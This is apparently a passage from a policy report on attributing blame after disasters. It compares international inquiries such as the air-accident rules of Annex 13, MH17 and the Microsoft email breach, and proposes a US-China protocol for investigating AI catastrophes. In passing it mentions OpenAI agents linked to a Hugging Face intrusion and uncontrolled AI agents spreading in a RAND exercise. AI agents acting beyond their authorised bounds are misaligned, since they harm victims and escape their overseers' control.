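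| Chinese intrusion into Microsoft email, 2023 | Yes | Eight US officials and four outside experts | None | None | The US homeland security secretary |

### The rules for air accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes rules for how countries investigate air accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020), the country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, though it can hand the work to another country. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where the airline is based, may also each send a representative. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, help read the flight recorders and join the discussions about causes. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights.

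If an American-built aircraft crashes in Iran, the United States is entitled to take part in the investigation, even though the two countries have no diplomatic relations. Nobody has to negotiate right after the crash over whether the United States may take part.

The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. According to the annex, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Courts and police must do that separately. People who fear prosecution may stop talking to investigators, so investigators don't release witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that disclosure matters more than confidentiality.

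The lead country must send ICAO a preliminary report within thirty days, but ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the country may keep it confidential. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, the 2024 edition of the annex adds that investigators should publish the established facts within thirty days if an accident attracts unusual public attention. A final report should follow within twelve months if possible. Otherwise, the lead country must publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the accident.

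Participating countries can comment on the draft report. The lead country must then either change the draft or, if the commenting countries wish, append their comments. This matters when a country investigates a foreign product. Ethiopia's final report on the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX concentrated on Boeing's software, while the American accident board thought it contained too little about the crew. The board published its comments itself in December 2022, complaining that Ethiopia had linked to an outdated version instead of appending them.

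Foreign representatives may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the lead country's consent, which makes false stories harder to expose. A representative who sees missile fragments while the host government is suggesting engine failure can't tell the public without that consent.

### Two airliners and two kinds of denial

On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 crashed shortly after leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault and dismissed reports of a missile strike as American psychological warfare. The next day, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said intelligence indicated that an Iranian missile had hit the aircraft, and the *New York Times* published a video of the strike. Iran admitted on January 11 that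 its forces had shot the airliner down by mistake. Even then, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif attributed the error to a crisis caused by "US adventurism".

Annex 13 helped bring about the admission, since Ukrainian experts were already in Tehran and would have found it hard to miss the damage. But the intelligence and the video would probably have exposed Iran's story as false without them, and the inquiry had published no finding about a missile when Iran confessed. The Option Space recounts that the Soviet Union likewise acknowledged the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. In both cases, the government changed its story because foreigners had evidence it couldn't control.

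After Iran admitted shooting down the airliner, the drawback of letting it lead the investigation became clearer. Investigators did not read the flight recorders until July, in Paris. The final report came in March 2021, two months late, and blamed an air-defence crew that had misaligned its equipment and mistaken the airliner for a threat. Canadian accident investigators complained that the report explained what had happened but not why.

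Governments made accusations about the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 before investigators reported their findings. A missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, killing all 298 people on board. President Obama said the next day that the missile had come from territory held by Russian-backed separatists, and the United States and the European Union tightened sanctions on Russia before the end of the month. Russia's defence ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been close to the airliner.

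Ukraine handed the safety inquiry to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens. In October 2015, the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the warhead was of a type carried by the Buk, a Russian-made missile launched from the ground, and ruled out an attack by another aircraft. It also said Ukraine had sufficient reason to close its airspace before the crash. It did not say who had fired the missile.

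A separate criminal inquiry by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine took up that question. Russia vetoed a proposed UN tribunal in July 2015. The criminal investigators traced the launcher to a Russian anti-aircraft brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist, tried in their absence, of murder. ICAO's governing council found in May 2025 that Russia had breached the Chicago Convention, and the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible that July. Russia rejected both rulings.

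Russia's leaders still had not accepted responsibility for the downing of Flight MH17 after eleven years of findings, but Russian denials changed. In June 2015, while the Dutch investigation was still under way, the Russian state company that makes the Buk said that one of its missiles had hit the airliner, fired from an area it said Ukraine controlled. The damage to the wreckage had made it hard to defend the claim that a fighter jet shot the plane down, and it was easier to keep disputing where a missile came from.

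The case shows how an inquiry that assigns no blame can still limit false accusations. The Dutch Safety Board could refute the claim about a jet without naming a culprit, and Russia sent representatives to the safety inquiry even though it took no part in the criminal one. After an AI catastrophe, investigators might establish that someone had altered a model after its release without saying who. That would contradict some accusations against the developer, although a leader could still make a vaguer one.

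### An inquiry that Russia could end

In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's vote, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Its staff came from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A separate OPCW mission determined whether an attack had taken place, and the mechanism then tried to identify those responsible.

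The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine in three attacks and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas. Russia disputed the findings against its Syrian ally, yet in November 2016 it voted to extend the mechanism's mandate for a year. On October 24, 2017, it vetoed another extension. Two days later, the mechanism reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the mechanism closed.

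Its successor was harder to stop because no country has a veto at the OPCW. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself. The new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one in Douma that killed 43 people, but President Bashar al-Assad's government refused to work with them.

These findings all came too late to guide the leaders who retaliated. President Trump ordered missile strikes three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, more than six months before the mechanism's report. The United States, Britain and France struck a week after Douma, nearly five years before the successor's finding. The investigators later supported the leaders' accusations and gave diplomats and prosecutors an official record, though the Syrian and Russian governments continued to deny the accusations. These cases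 show that leaders were willing to act before anyone independent had checked their accusations, but not that early accusations are usually false.

### When governments have to improvise an inquiry

Asking for an inquiry into a disaster can sound like an accusation. When Australia called for an independent inquiry into COVID-19 in April 2020, China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. The next month, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing.

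In May 2020, the World Health Assembly, made up of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), asked for a study of the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. The WHO and China then negotiated its terms, and foreign experts reached Wuhan only in January 2021. Their joint report with Chinese scientists called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed more investigation. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

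Chinese officials cited the report as proof that the virus had not come from the laboratory, and in July 2021 they rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase. Many scientists outside China became more interested in the theory of a laboratory leak, which the report had nearly dismissed. President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to do their own review. The mission therefore left other governments looking for an inquiry they could trust. By then, Americans had spent a year arguing about whom to blame.

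Denmark, Germany and Sweden each investigated the explosions that ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany in September 2022. An adviser to Ukraine's president called the explosions a Russian terrorist attack, and President Putin blamed the "Anglo-Saxons". Sweden declined to form a joint team with the other two countries because some of its evidence was too sensitive to share. Russia, whose state gas company had a stake in the pipelines, had no part in any of these inquiries. In March 2023 it asked the UN Security Council for an international inquiry, but only China and Brazil supported the request.

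Sweden and Denmark closed their inquiries in February 2024 without publicly naming a suspect. German prosecutors continued and concluded that a group of Ukrainians had planted the explosives. Italy extradited one suspect to Germany in November 2025, but a Polish court refused to hand over another. Ukraine's government denies any involvement. If the prosecutors are right, the early accusations against both Russia and the "Anglo-Saxons" were wrong. Yet hardly any of the officials who pointed to Russia seem to have publicly corrected themselves, and Putin suffered no obvious loss. This suggests $L$ is small when the truth takes years to emerge.

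One advantage of separate inquiries is that no government could have stopped all three. If each independently had an even chance of surviving, at least one would survive 87.5% of the time. But nobody had to publish a common account by any date, so politicians could say what they liked for two years.

### How one board blamed both a foreign group and an American company

In May 2023, hackers began reading the email of American officials who dealt with China, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador in Beijing, Nicholas Burns. They broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers got in and who was at fault for letting it happen. President Biden had created the Board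 by executive order in 2021, modelled loosely on the agency that investigates American transport accidents.

Microsoft's email service admits anyone who presents a valid token, a piece of data signed with a secret key. The hackers had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft made in 2016, so they could forge tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a major outage that year. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made the system accept it for business and government accounts too. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could have opened almost any account on the service.

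The State Department noticed the intrusion in June because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access. The Commerce Department had not bought those logs, and Microsoft couldn't supply them later because it had never collected them. Much of what investigators could learn therefore depended on which logs each department had bought before the attack.

The Board treated the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, as affiliated with the Chinese government, but it added little to that attribution. Microsoft had publicly described the group as China-based in July 2023, the FBI and CISA judged the campaign consistent with a state's work, and Google linked the group to the hackers who broke into Google in 2009. Some of the footnotes supporting the link to China say only "Anonymized". The Board did not identify who in Beijing ordered the operation, so in Malik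 and colleagues' terms it addressed technical attribution but not command.

The Board was much more specific about Microsoft. It wrote that the intrusion "should never have happened" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It found that other cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked. It also concluded that the 2016 key would no longer have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. Even with a working key, the hackers could not have got into the State Department's accounts if the system had rejected consumer keys for business accounts.

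The hackers are still responsible for the harm they caused, even though Microsoft failed to prevent it. After most cyberattacks, people argue as if only one side could be at fault, and a company may encourage that by stressing how skilled the attacker was.

The Board also got Microsoft to correct a public statement. On September 6, 2023, the company published an explanation for the theft of the key. It said that a crashed system had saved a copy of its memory with the key inside, and that the hackers had probably found it there. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence that the saved copy contained the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but didn't correct the public explanation. When the Board kept asking about a correction, Microsoft first called the errors "not material", and later said that explaining its deliberations would reveal legally privileged advice. It published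 the correction on March 12, 2024, eight days before the date on the Board's report, and still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

The Board had no power to compel any of this. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, perhaps because refusing would have put its large government sales at risk. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) recounts that after the report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "Do Security" when security conflicted with another priority. In June 2024, members of a House committee questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who accepted responsibility for every problem the Board had identified. In this case, the inquiry changed what leaders said, at least in business, and gave politicians something to discuss besides China.

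This case is still easier than an AI catastrophe would be. Nobody died, and the charge against China was already eight months old, so the Board didn't have to contradict a president. Eight of its twelve members represented the federal government, including the FBI, the NSA and CISA. The Board criticised the government's security standards for cloud services, but far more gently than it criticised Microsoft. A board with similar membership might find it harder to conclude that officials had ignored a warning before hundreds of people died.

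The Board was also slow. The homeland security secretary announced the review in August 2023, about two months after the State Department had detected the intrusion, and the Board finished seven months later. Greene, a former official who led the drafting of the order that created the Board, thinks a review should never begin during an incident, because the people the Board needs to question are busy containing the damage. That is sensible for a review of security practices, but it means the president would have little to announce on the first evening of a catastrophe.

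### January 2025

The Board never finished its next review, of the Salt Typhoon intrusions. On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, acting homeland security secretary Benjamin Huffman ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. In his memo, quoted in Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and invited the departing members to reapply.

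The order does not look like an attempt to stop this review, because it also covered a committee that advised the Coast Guard on Great Lakes navigation, according to a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that replacing members is fairly standard when administrations change, though she regretted anything that might delay the review. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, accused Trump of trying to fill the Board with loyalists.

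Whatever the motive, the dismissals interrupted the review at an early stage. Katie Moussouris, a former member, said that any new members would probably have to start from scratch (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Troy Edgar, Trump's nominee for deputy secretary, backed the dismissals and said the Board would return "at the right time" (MeriTalk). In May, senators wrote to the department asking it to re-establish the Board (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). By September, Greene wrote, the administration had appointed nobody, although it had left the executive order in force.

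The public already knew whom the government blamed for Salt Typhoon. A finished review might also have identified which American companies had left themselves open to attack, as the Microsoft review did. Dismissing the review board's members therefore left the public with an official account of the foreign attacker but not of any failures by American companies, even if nobody intended that.

DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (February 2024) had already pointed out that the Board rested on an executive order alone, and argued that such a body needs protection from changes of government. The Department of Homeland Security's draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have established the Board by statute and given its outside members two-year terms. But fixed terms protect members only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissing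 them, and no law can make a reluctant secretary choose good replacements.

Greene would also give the Board a limited power to compel evidence and separate its staff from CISA. While Salt Typhoon was still under investigation, companies worried that whatever they told CISA, which was helping them respond, would reach the Board. They were more comfortable confiding in the FBI and the intelligence agencies. An inquiry with a reputation for assigning fault can make evidence harder to collect in the first weeks. Annex 13 is meant to avoid this problem by keeping safety investigators apart from prosecutors.

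### How far the cases can be trusted

Six disasters are too few to show which feature of an investigation matters most, especially since the features occur together. The Wuhan mission had no prior mandate, no power to compel evidence and no deadline, so nobody can tell which of these hampered it. The disasters also differ in ways unrelated to the investigations' rules. For example, missile fragments survive in a field for months, but a virus's first host may never be found.

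Other comparisons of crises do find that preparation helps. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, conclude from the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 that governments respond best through institutions that already exist. *The Option Space* reaches a similar conclusion about international agreements. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated two conventions within five months because the International Atomic Energy Agency was there to draft them. *The Option Space* also finds that agreements are more likely when the cause of a disaster is clear, which it would not be in an ambiguous AI catastrophe. Both studies examine whether a crisis led to new rules, but governments can agree on new rules while lying about who was at fault.

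None of these cases were chosen at random. The Option Space says it picked well-documented events that people often cite in discussions of AI governance. The disasters in the table were chosen because governments fought over them, which probably makes inquiries look weaker than they are. Many crashes investigated under Annex 13 might have been the fault of a foreign manufacturer, airline or air traffic controller, but most of these never became diplomatic incidents. Some were easy to explain. In others, a minister may have been ready to blame a foreign company but decided to wait for the thirty-day report, a decision that is hard to study because it leaves very little evidence.

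## Which arrangements for AI incidents could blunt foreign blame?

A minister can wait for the thirty-day report on an air crash because somebody already has a duty to write it, but nobody has that duty after an AI disaster. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a designated line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. An alert could help engineers in both countries, but the public wouldn't hear it. It wouldn't show voters that an accusation was false or give a president anything to announce on the first evening.

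### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Both governments described the agreement in a few lines after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), covers a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (President Trump's preferred name for AI) and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but keeps the word "AI". The announcement from the state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), adds nothing about how the channel would work.

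*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security but gave no details. After the summit, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. On November 17, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent wanted the alerts to be swift but had set no deadline.

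The AI dialogue was due to meet again in November, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that it would cover testing methods as well as the alert channel. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the main AI result announced was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's calls for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions the alert channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)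 reported that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI.

Human control of weapons wouldn't prevent hasty blame, because a president could still retaliate against the wrong country. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. Bessent, who did most to create the channel, could therefore be among the first to accuse China after a disaster. Trump and Xi can return to the subject in December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

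Earlier agreements offer little to build on. In May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced only that the governments would talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counted only one concrete understanding on AI before the new dialogue, reached in Lima in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not continue after the American administration changed, mainly because of how Washington had staffed them. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. In 2026 the most prominent American official was the treasury secretary, whose department doesn't investigate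 cyberattacks.

Communication lines between the United States and China have often failed when they were needed. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and a hotline for disputes about those requests. The talks that supported the promise stopped after 2017. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China suspended the maritime meetings in 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan,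 and they resumed only in 2024.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by private groups. The governments would use other means to handle clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state. Beijing and Washington might not accept anything more ambitious. But after an ambiguous catastrophe, nobody would yet know which kind of incident it was, and an accusation would give either government a reason to stop using the channel. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that countries which deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation, and the channel would be most useful when that risk arises.

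### Who could already establish facts across a border?

The European Union has the strongest reporting duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code for these developers adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters. The Act covers American and Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU, and the Commission can demand documents from them and evaluate the models itself. European officials could therefore question both Anthropic and Alibaba, which few other authorities can do. But they must protect trade secrets, and they have no power over a Chinese ministry or a small hosting company in Shenzhen with no European business.

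Some outside evaluators already work inside American developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, who each work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. After a disaster, evaluators with access to the right logs might establish within days whether a company's system was involved. Americans would probably trust them more than the company, but Beijing might not, since the company chose them.

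The White House Accord of September 2026 covers preparation for incidents, not their investigation. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. An auditor might discover that a developer keeps poor logs in time for the developer to fix them before a disaster, which would make a later investigation easier.

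| Arrangement | Evidence it can reach | Could it establish facts across the US-China border? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whatever the other government chooses to share | No, since nobody has to prove anything |
| EU reporting duties | Documents and models of companies that operate in Europe | Partly, for developers but not operators or governments |
| Embedded evaluators | Records inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No, but they could show that an American system was involved |
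| Audits under the Accord | Internal controls at six American companies | No |

None of these arrangements could reliably show who ran a Chinese model on a rented server, or whether an official had ordered the attack. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House argue for preparing before a crisis, and their argument is especially strong for rules about evidence. After a disaster, each government will judge a rule by whom it helps, but beforehand neither knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused, so both have some reason to want fair rules.

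### A protocol for the two governments

A pre-agreed investigation could fill this gap. The seven steps below are a proposal, and their effects on the probability of exposure and the gain from accusing early are inferred.

| Step | Rule | Effect on exposure probability | Effect on the gain from accusing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The inquiry starts automatically when certain conditions are met | Raises it | Lowers it, since the leader can announce an inquiry |
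| Preservation | Companies save logs, parameters and compute records within 24 hours | Raises it | None |
| Technical group | Thirteen investigators, named in advance | Raises it | Lowers it slightly |
| Secret evidence | Three members read it and report whether it supports the charge | Raises it slightly | None |
| Staged findings | Separate findings on the model, the operator and the state | Raises it for precise charges | Lowers it |
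| Fixed publication | Findings appear on days 5, 30 and 90, and nobody can veto them | Raises it most | Lowers it, since waiting has an end date |
| Self-defence | Each government may protect its networks throughout | None | Lowers it, since the leader can act without naming a culprit |

### Starting the inquiry and saving the evidence

The inquiry would start if at least ten people had died or an essential service had failed for a day, if an AI system appeared to have played a part, and if either some evidence pointed to the other country or a senior official had publicly blamed it. A public accusation after such an incident would therefore trigger the inquiry. Either government could confirm that the conditions were met, so neither could block the inquiry by disputing them.

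This trigger would not have started an inquiry into any of the main AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the Hugging Face intrusion and the attacks in Taiwan and South Korea, nobody died and apparently no essential service failed for a day. The disaster in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise would have triggered an inquiry as soon as an official publicly voiced suspicion of China.

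A lower threshold would catch more incidents, but it would also cover ordinary espionage, which both governments practise and would not sign an agreement to investigate. Under the higher threshold, the investigators would get no practice, so they would need yearly exercises, perhaps on a real but minor incident that the victim agreed to share.

Preservation has to begin before anyone decides who may see the records. In the hospital case, technicians would copy the infected disks before reinstalling the servers, provided this didn't delay patient care. Developers would save the relevant logs and a copy of the model as it was that night. Cloud companies would save records of who rented which machines, when, and how they paid. Each company would send the investigators a hash of its saved files, which would reveal any later alteration. A matching hash can't show that the files were genuine when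 they were saved, so investigators would need records from several companies.

Under American law, the authorities can already order communications providers to preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the order once. The United States also belongs to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty whose members can ask one another to preserve computer data quickly. China is not a member, so the protocol would need its own rule for a server in Shenzhen. Employees would also need a written promise that giving records to the investigators would not lead to prosecution for espionage.

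Developers will object to opening their records, which contain customers' data and trade secrets, but they would not have to send copies abroad. Investigators could ask a company narrow questions on its own premises, such as whether any account had sent commands to the hospitals' network addresses between one and five in the morning. An evaluator already working there could check the answer. The largest developers in both countries would have to answer such questions within 48 hours, whether or not anyone suspected them.

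A developer that had caused the disaster might still lie, so answering falsely would have to be a crime in both countries. This would need legislation, which companies would probably lobby against. A voluntary promise from the companies that signed the White House Accord might be an easier start, but it is weakest when a developer fears prosecution.

### Who investigates, and who reads the secrets?

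The technical group would have four members from each country and five from other countries, whom both governments had accepted by name. Each member would have a substitute and serve a term that continued through a change of administration. Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, said the American alert proposal lacked a key element, private-sector involvement. Companies hold most of the evidence, so the group should include engineers who have worked for developers and cloud providers, but exclude anyone with a stake in the system under investigation.

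If either government withdrew its members, nine would remain, and if both did, the five from other countries could continue. Governments could still make the members' work useless by denying them access. But Americans would be less likely to believe that a finding was a Chinese trick if American engineers had signed it, and the Chinese public would be less likely to believe it was an American trick if Chinese engineers had. A leader who made a false accusation would therefore have more to lose. However, Trump's July speech about the 2020 election showed that a president can also treat American officials as part of a plot.

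Secret evidence is harder to deal with because intelligence agencies will not give a rival a list of their informants. Under the protocol, an agency that wanted the group to consider secret evidence would show it to three members from other countries. They would report only whether the evidence supported the charge, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. If an agency refused to show its evidence, the group would publish the charge with a note that it had not examined the evidence.

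American agencies might well refuse to show their best sources even to a Swiss or Singaporean reader, but they could still use what they know to help the group. An agency that had learned from an intercepted message which server the attackers used could suggest that investigators request that server's records, without revealing how it knew. This would often work for identifying an operator but seldom for identifying who gave the order, because there may be no evidence of the order outside intelligence files.

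### Findings on days 5, 30 and 90

The group would report on the model by day 5, on the operator by day 30 and on any state role by day 90. If it did not know, it would have to say so publicly. The first report would also have to state that the nationality of a model's developer does not show who ran the model. Reporters could quote that statement if a senator claimed that China had attacked the hospitals.

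The dates seem ambitious, since the United States took from about three weeks to almost eight months to make its accusations over Sony, SolarWinds and NotPetya. AI can speed up attribution, as it did for Hugging Face, but Dream couldn't identify the model behind the attack on Taiwan even with the attackers' own files. The group would often have to publish "not known" on day 90.

Such a finding would make it harder for a leader to claim certainty, but it would not expose a leader who had made an accusation, because it would not prove the accusation false. An independent figure below the 60% threshold that Jardine and colleagues found might weaken public demand for retaliation, but only if people heard the group's figure as well as the president's.

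The dates matter only if nobody can stop publication. Russia used its veto to end the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, and China controlled the terms of the mission to Wuhan. Under the protocol, every member would hold a copy of the draft and have the right to publish it on the due date. Members who disagreed would add their own statements, so the group would not need a vote. A government could ask for redactions to protect a source or an unrepaired security flaw, but the published version would mark each redaction and name the government that requested it. The group would also need several years of funding in advance.

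No protocol can stop a president from accusing China on the second day, and Washington or Beijing could withdraw from the agreement. But the protocol would change what other people can do. Allies could decline to join sanctions before day 30, opposition politicians could ask why the president was so sure, and officials who doubted the charge could point to a public timetable instead of leaking. This would probably have little influence on a leader whose supporters distrust every official finding, but it would matter more to one who is unsure of the charge and needs a respectable reason to wait.

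### Acting before the findings

A government under attack can't wait 90 days to defend itself, so the protocol would leave it free to disconnect infected networks, block hostile servers, repair software and warn other hospitals. Governments would promise to delay only punishment, such as sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack, until the first relevant finding. The promise would have an exception for armed self-defence, because no government would sign without one, but a president determined to retaliate could stretch the exception.

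The main objection is that the guilty would gain time. A Chinese agency that had attacked the hospitals could use the first month to wipe servers and prepare a cover story. Automatic preservation reduces that advantage, and refusing to cooperate would become more suspicious. Return to the invented numbers used earlier for such refusals: a 30% chance that the Chinese state is responsible, and a 95% chance that a guilty government would refuse. If an innocent government would refuse only 10% of the time, because it had already promised to share them and would receive American records in return, then a refusal would raise the chance of guilt to

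$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 80\%$$

A guilty government that understood this would pretend to cooperate and hand over false records. It would have to make them match the records of banks, foreign cloud companies and the victims, which is difficult but not impossible for an intelligence service. The protocol would give such a government some extra time, which is one disadvantage of protecting innocent governments from punishment.

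### The protocol in the three scenarios

| Scenario | Probably known by day 5 | Probably known by day 90 | Probably still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign open-weights model | The model and its developer | Who hosted the copy, perhaps the operator | Whether Beijing was careless to allow the release |
| Cyberattack of unclear origin | Some tools and servers | Perhaps the operator | Who gave the order, or tolerated the attackers |
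| Domestic frontier system | The system, if its developer answers honestly | How it failed | Whether a foreigner sabotaged it, and whether officials were careless |

In the hospital case, the group could quickly confirm which AI model was used because anyone can download the original. By day 5, the public would know that a Chinese company had made it and that nobody knew who had run it. That would make it riskier for a president to accuse the Chinese army of carrying out the attack. However, as the earlier model of the leader's choice predicts, the president could instead accuse Beijing of letting it happen, and the protocol would do little to stop that.

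The group could establish which safety tests the developer had run and when it had published the model. The group probably could not establish what Chinese officials had known, because no government will let foreigners search its internal files. Washington would be just as unwilling to show Chinese investigators what it had known about an American model. Even if the members saw every file, they might disagree about whether the officials had been negligent, because the two countries have no agreed standard of care.

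The AI dialogue could make "Beijing was careless" partly a question of fact if its exchange on testing methods led to a short list of tests that every developer should run before releasing a powerful model. Investigators could then report that the developer had skipped a test or that officials had ignored the result. Such a finding might justify foreign blame. But in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation, and a common list would also expose American companies to charges of negligence. Until such a list exists, the protocol would mainly restrain accusations about who carried out an attack.

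The cyberattack of unclear origin is the hardest case. The evidence might be spread over servers in ten countries, eight of them outside the agreement, and there would probably be no useful finding by day 5. The protocol would still give the president an inquiry to announce and keep engineers from both countries in contact. If uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, as in RAND's exercise, that contact could be more useful than any finding about blame. Both governments would already have named people they trusted to receive information about the agents' spread.

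The protocol would probably work best when a domestic frontier system had failed. If a similar rule had existed in July 2026, every major developer would have had to search its logs soon after Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16. With a 48-hour deadline, OpenAI might have recognised its agents by July 18 instead of July 20. After a disaster with many deaths, a two-day delay could be long enough for the president to accuse China before the developer came forward. A legal duty to answer would also make disclosure depend less on whether the developer wanted to confess.

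In this scenario, if no evidence pointed to China and no official accused it, the trigger would not be met and the joint group would not investigate. That limit is sensible, since Americans would not want Chinese investigators inside an American laboratory after a purely American accident, but it means the United States needs its own inquiry for such cases. The group would also struggle to disprove a charge of sabotage.

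### Cheaper substitutes

Washington could set up a domestic inquiry board without asking Beijing. It would resemble the Cyber Safety Review Board, but a law would give it fixed terms, a limited power to compel evidence and a duty to publish first findings within 30 days. The president could announce its investigation on the first evening. The board would be well placed to investigate an American developer and could examine an American hospital network's failures. But it would have no access to records in Shenzhen, and Beijing would reject whatever it found about China.

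Laboratories in other countries could test models at little cost. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already sends samples to designated laboratories that have passed regular tests. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the organisation confirmed which chemical had been used but did not name who was responsible. After an attack with an open-weights model, laboratories in Singapore and Switzerland, for example, could compare a model from a hospital server with the published original and report whether someone had altered it. But Britain's prime minister blamed Russia for the Skripal poisoning a month before the organisation reported, so a laboratory would need to work very quickly to influence the first accusation.

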